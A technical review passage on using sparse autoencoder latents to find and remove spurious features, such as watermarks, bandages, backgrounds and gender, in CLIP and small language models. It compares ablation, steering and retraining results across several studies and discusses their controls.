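Ablating the latents as a repair could remove medical evidence, because latent 2703 may mix such evidence with a background artefact. In the robust probe, this latent counts slightly towards melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if it reflects redness in the lesion itself.

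### Muting the bandage latents

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues switch off latents while keeping the classifier frozen in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN, April 2026). They use AlexNet and ResNet-50, two older image networks fine-tuned on each task, instead of CLIP. In their ISIC data, the shortcut is a coloured bandage, which appears in half of the benign pictures but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The worst group is malignant lesions with bandages. They also test on Waterbirds.

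The method trains an autoencoder on the activations just before the classifier. It then ranks latents by the correlation between their activation and the presence of the shortcut in a small annotated set, and sets the top 1% to zero. The annotated set has equal numbers from all four groups, so bandages and diagnosis are uncorrelated in it. This avoids the problem in the carton example, where a latent for the object itself ranked high because the watermark and the label were correlated.

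The next table includes Deep Feature Reweighting for comparison, which keeps the features fixed and retrains the last layer on data balanced across groups. Values are worst-group accuracies in per cent, with 25 or 200 annotated images per group.

| Data and network | Unedited | Latents muted, 25 | Latents muted, 200 | Retrained, 25 | Retrained, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 47.0 | 66.1 |
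| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 83.4 |

Muting worked best for ResNet-50 on ISIC, where it corrected about 41 of the 100 worst-group test pictures and raised average accuracy from 71.6% to 83.0%. With few annotations, muting usually beat retraining. With 200 annotations per group, retraining did better than muting on both AlexNet tasks and about as well on ResNet-50.

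The method gives the classifier the edited reconstruction in place of the original activation, so the gains may partly come from dropping the reconstruction error. The table has no row for reconstruction alone or for random latents. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted the first latents, which suggests that the muting itself mattered. Accuracy then stayed level until they had muted more than 70% of all latents. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it may also mean that many latents are inactive or redundant, so the result is weaker evidence about the particular 1%.

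### SHIFT: testing both kinds of probe

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported results for both a frozen and a retrained probe on a language model. They introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the explanations of influential latents and removes the irrelevant latents. They trained a linear classifier on biographies using Pythia-70M, a small model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

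They used attribution to estimate each latent's effect on the classifier, which left 67 latents to inspect. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the profession, for example because a latent promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. The table's gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the profession paired with the person's gender in training. The ideal is 50%, because the test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

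| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Latents ablated, classifier frozen | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Latents ablated, classifier retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The frozen row shows that the original classifier relied on the 55 latents. The retrained row is more impressive because Marks and colleagues retrained on the same biased biographies. If a usable copy of gender had remained, as in the colour example, the new classifier would probably have relied on it. In a later run, ablating the same number of random latents left worst-group accuracy at 24.4%.

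That later work also tested a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Worst-group accuracy rose from 18.2% to only 50.0% with the classifier frozen, but to 92.9% after retraining. The ablation had damaged some of the information the old classifier used to identify professions, and retraining let the new one compensate for the damage.

Critics have objected that the benchmark is too easy to show that autoencoders are useful. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on an early layer. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT after retraining. On the later layer that SHIFT's classifier uses, deleting the words gave 86.5% overall, still far above the original. When they ablated only the ten latents at the word-embedding stage, worst-group accuracy rose to 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from ablating all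 55. SHIFT may therefore have worked mainly by indirectly deleting gendered words.

The objection doesn't undermine the causal result for this classifier, but it does mean the method might fail on a shortcut that isn't tied to a few obvious words. SHIFT still has the advantage that inspecting latents can reveal a shortcut nobody had thought to delete.

Melanoma detection has an equally simple baseline. Once a researcher knows about the red tint, they can randomly vary the red channel in the training images and fit an ordinary probe. Comparing this with the shifts along $u$ would show whether the latent helps fix the problem or only helps find it.

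### Is zero-shot classification safer?

Dreyer and colleagues also compared how well text-based and linear classifiers separate true pictures of an ImageNet class from distractors, which are pictures of something else that tend to score high for that class. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true picture scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor. If three true pictures score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22 and two distractors score 0.25 and 0.20, the true picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

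Most distractors came from their search for latents with unexpectedly high attributions. They computed one AUC against the distractors and another against ordinary images of other classes. The text-based classifiers used either a short class name or a fuller description with several templates. The linear classifiers were trained on embeddings of ImageNet test images, only 50 per class.

Text-based classification was less affected by spurious correlations, but it was misled by text in the picture and did much worse when a class name was ambiguous. For instance, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and its text embedding has to cover both. A linear classifier learns from pictures of the intended meaning, so it doesn't have this problem. Fuller class descriptions raised the AUC by 0.135 for words with several meanings and by 0.060 for compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat".

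The way the distractors were collected probably exaggerates both differences. The search targeted pictures that scored high under text-based CLIP, which puts the text classifiers at a disadvantage. The spurious-correlation set also includes 50 known ImageNet artefacts from 2023 work by Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues, and artefacts of the training data are more likely to mislead a classifier fitted to ImageNet labels. A fairer test would collect distractors separately for each kind of classifier and test both kinds on all of them.

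On other datasets, zero-shot use isn't always safer. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 41.6% zero-shot to 70.2%. The 5% of training pictures with mismatched backgrounds give the model some evidence against relying on the background. In a version where the background always matches the bird in training, fine-tuning reached only 48.8%, about the same as zero-shot CLIP at 47.9%. Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the class weights, so a linear probe might behave differently.

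Zero-shot CLIP can also depend on backgrounds in datasets that are not artificial. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* removed spurious concepts from the embeddings of iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%. As on Waterbirds, the edit replaces each embedding with a partial reconstruction, which may account for some of the increase.

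Conversely, biased training data doesn't always produce a biased classifier. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a planned test of whether autoencoders isolate a spurious feature in Waterbirds, because the three encoders it used, including the CLIP-type model SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the background correlation at all. The paper doesn't explain why, but perhaps the birds were easy enough to recognise that the background added little. An ablation experiment should therefore first confirm that the unedited classifier makes more errors when the spurious feature points to the wrong class.

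### Fine-tuning CLIP with an autoencoder

Fine-tuning also complicates causal tests, because the latents found in the original encoder may no longer describe the fine-tuned one. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues measured this on a base-sized CLIP model in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026). After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the active latents were the same as before. The original autoencoder's squared error was 128% of the variance of the new embeddings, which is worse than always predicting their average. Ablating the old "watermark latent" in such a model would therefore reveal very little about watermarks.

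Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties during fine-tuning. The first applies when a latent that was inactive on a picture in the original CLIP becomes active on it. The second, in the notation used for the edits above, is

$$\|e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}\|^2,$$

which discourages changes that the autoencoder can't express. The model can still strengthen or weaken the latents that were already active. With both penalties, 78% of the active latents stayed the same and the unexplained variance was 25%, close to the original 22%.

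The autoencoder contributed little to the gain in robustness on ImageNet. Average accuracy across four altered versions of the dataset was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 64.5% with a simple penalty on the squared change in the embedding, and 64.6% with SAE-FT. The difference between SAE-FT and the simple penalty was larger on iWildCam photographs from a different distribution, where SAE-FT scored 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6) and the simple penalty scored 34.7 on a 100-point measure that weights all species equally. This could be because SAE-FT relies less on familiar backgrounds or because it recognises the animals better.

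Morelli and colleagues don't test any named spurious feature, and their penalties would not stop CLIP from learning to rely more on one. If an image already activates a watermark latent, fine-tuning can make that activation ten times stronger without triggering the first penalty. It won't trigger the second either if the reconstruction error stays the same. Preventing this would require penalizing the watermark latent itself, or training on data in which watermarks don't predict the label.

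## How many discovered features change predictions

The experiments so far edited latents that researchers had already singled out, so they don't show how common influential latents are. If an autoencoder finds 10,000 nameable features in CLIP, predictions might depend on ten of them or on most of them. The count depends on which latents researchers include, how they edit them and how large a change in predictions they require, and published figures differ on all three.

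### Steerability

Joseph and colleagues give the clearest count. They worked with the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and a vocabulary of 5,000 words. For each picture, they converted its similarities to the 5,000 text embeddings into probabilities that add up to 1. They then clamped one latent at 150 on every patch and computed the probabilities again. If $P_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ on picture $i$ before the edit and $\tilde P_i(w)$ the probability after it, the steerability of latent $j$ over $N$ pictures is

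$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{w}\left(\tilde P_i(w) - P_i(w)\right)^2.$$

The score is high if the edit concentrates the probability on a few words. If CLIP's original probabilities are thinly spread and the edit moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words, the score is about $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. A score of 1 then means that all the probability goes to one word, and 0.10 corresponds to an even split among ten.

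In a sample of 12,000 latents, about a quarter of the autoencoder's total, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10. About 100 latents (0.8% of the sample) pushed all the probability onto a single word.

The score doesn't depend on whether the words belong together. A latent that raised "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that raised two words for trees. A latent can also score badly because the vocabulary has no word for what it represents. One latent raised "sand", "desert", "beach" and "shell", with none standing out, and Joseph and colleagues think the right word was missing. This could easily happen with spurious features, since no single word means "pale lettering across the middle of the picture".

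Joseph and colleagues also counted how many of the 5,000 words they could reach by steering. They reached about 550 words with a quarter of the latents and about 50 with a quarter of the layer's ordinary neurons. But the layer has only 768 neurons, so this compares about 12,000 latents with 192 neurons. That is about one word for every 22 latents and one for every four neurons. The autoencoder reaches more words because it has 64 times as many units. Joseph and colleagues note that the share of steerable units is about the same in both.

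A latent may affect ordinary pictures far less than it does when clamped at 150. Only normalisation and projection follow the last layer, so a latent at 150 dominates the result. Suppose a picture's activation has length 10 in the direction of "cat", and a dragon latent points at a right angle to it. With the dragon latent at 2, the cosine similarity is 0.98 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dragon". With the latent at 150, the similarities are 0.07 and 1.00. The latent is perfectly steerable, yet zeroing it on the original picture would leave the prediction as "cat". Its steerability score would be the same even if it were never active on any real picture, because clamping sets the activation directly.

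A latent with a low score can still be harmful. A water latent that spread the probability evenly over 50 words, including "lake", "river" and "boat", would score about 0.02, but it could still change whether the prediction is "waterbird" or "landbird".

### Latents whose removal flips a prediction

A more direct approach is to zero each latent and count the predictions that change. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, do this as part of a method for repairing zero-shot classifiers. One version, DIAL, needs the names of the spurious attributes, such as "male" and "female". The other, DIAL+, finds spurious latents without being told what to look for:

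1. It encodes every image embedding with an autoencoder, zeroes each latent in turn and decodes the result. A latent is influential on a picture if zeroing it changes the predicted class.
2. It picks out suspect pictures. These lie closer to the centre of another class than to that of their own predicted class, or have nearest neighbours with a different predicted class. This step uses CLIP's own predictions in place of true labels.
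3. For each influential latent, it counts the suspect pictures on which zeroing the latent changes the prediction. The latents with the highest counts become the spurious set.

The first step would give the number of discovered features that change predictions, but Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report how many latents pass it or how many end up in the spurious set.

A count of the latents that pass the test would need careful interpretation. A latent passes if it changes the prediction for a single image, so a larger dataset would let more latents through. The method also counts prediction changes on reconstructed embeddings, and some of those would not happen with the model's original embeddings.

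A latent can change many predictions without being spurious. When the task is to recognise blond hair, latents for blond hair should do so. Looking only at suspect pictures is meant to filter such latents out, but I doubt it always does. A photograph of dark-blond hair in poor light may well have neighbours with a different predicted class, and zeroing a legitimate hair latent can also change its prediction. The count also treats a flip from right to wrong the same as a flip from wrong to right.

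The repaired classifiers improve. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious feature. FMoW contains satellite images in 62 classes, and BiomedCLIP is a medical version of CLIP.

| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.89 | 83.47 | 83.42 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.35 | 85.24 | 85.15 |
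| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.37 | 52.82 | 42.26 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.93 | 68.69 | 69.18 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.06 | 19.90 | 19.24 |
| ISIC skin lesions, BiomedCLIP | 42.21 | 68.42 | 65.45 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.83 | 48.28 | 48.28 |

On CelebA with the large model, accuracy rises by about 12 points whether or not the method is given the attribute in advance. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, automatic detection helped very little. The percentages are consistent with the group of 2,255 landbirds on water, which would mean that DIAL+ classified 20 more pictures correctly. Overall accuracy stayed at 68.48%, so the other groups probably lost about as many. The COVID-19 figures are consistent with a worst group of 29 X-rays, in which case the improvement is one X-ray.

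On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, a simpler method without an autoencoder did better than DIAL, reaching 60.28%. It averages the text embeddings of prompts that combine each class with each background. DIAL's results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 68.69%, 56.01% or 41.51%, depending on which of three designs Yalavarthi and colleagues used. The number of influential latents presumably varies between the designs too.

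### Why the final projection is not a single-latent test

DIAL and DIAL+ zero latents only to find them. To repair the classifier, both take the directions of the selected latents, discard those that fit poorly with the group's average direction, and build a set of perpendicular unit vectors $Q$ that spans the rest. They then subtract a fraction $\lambda$ of everything the embedding contains in that space:

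$$\hat e_{\text{clean}} = \hat e - \lambda\, QQ^{\top}\hat e.$$

Like the projections in the watermark and face experiments, this edit removes more than the selected latents contributed. Suppose two selected latents have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. They span the whole plane, so with $\lambda = 1$ the edit also erases a useful, unselected latent at $(0, 1)$. If accuracy then improves, something in the plane was lowering it, but we can't tell which latent.

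Yalavarthi and colleagues found that projection worked better than zeroing the same latents. They suggest that zeroing leaves in place spurious latents that the search missed, while projection also removes what those latents add in the same space.

DIAL+ edits only the suspect pictures. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 69.18% when it edited only these pictures and 51.56% when it edited every picture. Nearly half of its 37-point gain therefore depends on choosing which pictures to edit.

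The source of the remaining gain isn't certain either. The equations apply the projection to reconstructed embeddings, but the algorithm that searches for the best settings applies it to the original embeddings. There are no results for reconstruction alone or for random latents.

### Failures that attributions flagged

Dreyer and colleagues ran their search for unexpectedly high attributions on ViT-B/16 and a fifth of the ImageNet training set. Each failure they found pairs one latent with one class, for example a latent for construction machinery with the bird class "crane". They sorted the failures by cause:

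| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Class name with several meanings | 76 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Written text in the picture | 21 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 |

Two thirds of the 232 cases come from the wording of class names. Only the other 78 involve text or spurious correlations.

These figures can't be converted into a share of latents. The autoencoder's 30,000 latents and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 30 million possible pairs, but most latents are inactive on most classes. Dreyer and colleagues also don't report how many flagged pairs they rejected by hand.

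"Failure" is defined fairly loosely here. A picture counted as a failure if its similarity to the class name was no more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average for real pictures of the class. About 93% of the real pictures meet that threshold if the scores follow a normal distribution. A picture of something else can also meet it and still score higher for its own class, so not every failure is a wrong prediction. Dreyer and colleagues also did not ablate the flagged latents.

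It is also unclear how many of the 57 spurious correlations are new, because the test set included the 50 known ImageNet artefacts from Neuhaus and colleagues. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), they chose 100 pairs of a class and a spurious component, then collected pictures that contain the spurious feature but not the object. They found the components with principal component analysis, not a sparse autoencoder.

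Dreyer and colleagues don't state how many of these 50 are among the 57. Their example pictures for the spurious category include some of the known artefacts, which suggests an overlap. But they also say their own search found more than 220 failures, which would be wrong if 50 of the 232 came from earlier work. The number of newly found spurious correlations could be anywhere from 7 to 57.

### Ablating the latents most active for a class

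Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, ablated latents in groups. Their autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 latents and takes all tokens from a late layer of CLIP ViT-B/16. Its latent activations on each token add up to about 28 on average, which suggests that clamping a single latent at 150 is extreme, though the scale may differ between models.

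For each ImageNet class, Lim and colleagues ranked latents by how many patches they were active on in that class's training images. They then measured zero-shot accuracy after switching off either the top $k$ latents or all the others.

Accuracy was 64.82% with all latents on, compared with 68.25% for unedited CLIP. The gap shows that the edit drops the reconstruction error. With all latents off, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Switching off a class's top latents lowered accuracy sharply, and switching off more of them lowered it further. Switching off the same number of random latents made little difference unless the number was large.

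Random latents are again a weak control, since only about 150 of the 49,152 are active on a typical token. A better comparison in the same experiment uses the latents most often active across the dataset. Removing these also had little effect, probably because they add to the scores of all classes alike.

The experiment shows that predictions depend on some of the latents typical of a class, but it doesn't separate the effect of the object from that of its surroundings, since the top latents for a duck may include some for water. Lim and colleagues ablated latents in groups, so they don't report how many change predictions individually.

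Their other main result confirms that such a number would depend on the classifier as well as the image encoder. They compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few learned tokens to both encoders. On half the classes of a flower dataset, this raised accuracy from 56.32% to 88.07%. On average, 10.81 latents per class were highly active before and after adaptation, and only about 0.02 moved into or out of the highly active group. So the adapted model mostly recognised the same things but connected them to the classes differently. EuroSAT, a satellite dataset, was an exception, with 4.1 newly active latents per class.

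### Two latents for one watermark

Testing latents one at a time can miss a feature that several of them share. Suppose CLIP has two identical watermark latents, and each adds 0.10 to the "carton" margin, which is the score for "carton" minus the score for the next-best class. CLIP answers "carton" when this margin is above zero. The table shows invented margins for three pictures.

| Margin without either latent | Both intact | One zeroed | Both zeroed | Latents that flip the answer alone |
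|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

When the rest of the picture contributes a margin of −0.05, the watermark determines the answer, but zeroing either of its two latents alone changes nothing. At −0.15, zeroing either one flips the answer, so the test counts two influential latents for a single cue. At 0.05, the answer doesn't depend on the watermark, but a single-latent test gives the same result as at −0.05.

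Zeroing latents one after another without restoring them doesn't solve this. For the picture with −0.05, the entire effect is attributed to whichever latent is zeroed last.

In this example, the effects on the margin add up, since each latent contributes 0.10 and the pair contributes 0.20. The effects of latents in earlier layers may not add up. Suppose both watermark latents are active, and a later unit outputs 1 if either is active and 0 otherwise. Zeroing one latent doesn't change the unit's output, but zeroing both changes it by 1. If the unit instead outputs 1 only when both latents are active, zeroing either one or both changes its output by 1, so the two single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

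### How well single effects add up in language models

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied three language models. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents, kept the reconstruction error, and recorded the model's response. They then tried to predict the response to removing other subsets by adding up one effect per latent.

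For ablation, the rank correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.978 across 18 combinations of model and task. Adding a term for each pair of latents increased the correlation in all 18 and raised the average to 0.996.

For steering, adding up the effects of turning up single latents predicted their combined effect much less well. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, tried 1,024 combinations and measured the response on 1,400 exam questions. Adding up single effects gave a rank correlation of 0.587 and left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including the effects of pairs raised the correlation to 0.779 and reduced the unexplained share to 39%.

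The good result for ablation doesn't fully justify testing one latent at a time. The effect that Ma and colleagues fit for each latent is an average over many random subsets, with about half of the other latents removed. For the unit that responds to either watermark latent, this method gives each latent an effect of 0.5, whereas zeroing one latent in the intact model gives 0. A researcher could find such duplicates in CLIP by removing random subsets of latents.

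Ma and colleagues also found that effects usually came closer to adding up in later layers, where less of the network remains to combine them. At CLIP's last layer, effects on class scores should add up fairly well, although changes in predictions still won't.

### The same latent in different contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a large joint effect in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The model had to find the label that its prompt attached to certain words. On questions it had answered correctly, zeroing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing nine other latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that each of the nine is necessary.

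The same selection rule, applied to a different type of autoencoder, yielded 25 latents for the task, but zeroing all 25 reduced accuracy only to 76.5%. So a longer list of latents doesn't necessarily contain more of what the model uses.

The main finding is that the same latent can have different effects in different contexts. The researchers zeroed each latent on many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next words. Few latents pushed the scores in a consistent direction. Latents that help the model copy a word from the prompt had especially variable effects, presumably because the affected word depends on which word the model is copying.

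A latent's effect can vary less between pictures in CLIP's last layer, because the latent always adds along the same direction there and only the normalisation depends on the picture. In earlier layers, attention can carry the effect to different places on different pictures. So a count from one dataset may not hold for another, even if the classes are the same.

### No separate counts for watermarks, text, backgrounds or people

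The table sets out what each study counted. In the DIAL+ row, "error dropped" means that the edit worked on reconstructed embeddings.

| Study | What it counts | Edit | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Latents, out of 12,000 sampled | One latent clamped at 150 | Steerability above 0.10 | 1,322 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Words reached, out of 5,000 | One latent clamped at 150 | Not stated | About 550 |
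| Yalavarthi and colleagues, DIAL+ | Latents in the whole autoencoder | One latent zeroed, error dropped | One changed prediction | Not reported |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Pairs of a latent and a class | None, attribution only | Unusually high attribution, then a check by hand | 232, of which 57 spurious |
| Lim and colleagues | Accuracy, not latents | A class's top latents zeroed together | None | No count |

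None of these studies or the ablation experiments in the earlier sections gives the share of watermark, text, background or demographic latents that change predictions. Joseph and colleagues did not sort their 12,000 latents by type. Dreyer and colleagues separated written text from spurious correlations, but they didn't divide the 57 any further or count the text latents that caused no failure.

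The targeted ablations can't show how many features change predictions because they test a chosen set as a whole. When Joseph and colleagues ablated 495 text latents, accuracy under typographic attack improved, but the effect might have come from 400 of them or from 20.

To measure the share of text latents that change predictions, a researcher could start with pairs of pictures that differ only in an added word and list every latent whose activation changes reliably. They could then zero these latents one at a time and in random subsets, preserving the reconstruction error and using equally active latents as controls. The result would apply only to one model, one autoencoder and one set of classes. If the true share were about 10%, a random sample of 400 text latents would give an estimate within about three percentage points. Watermarks may have only a handful of latents, in which case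 reporting each one's effect would be more useful than reporting a percentage.
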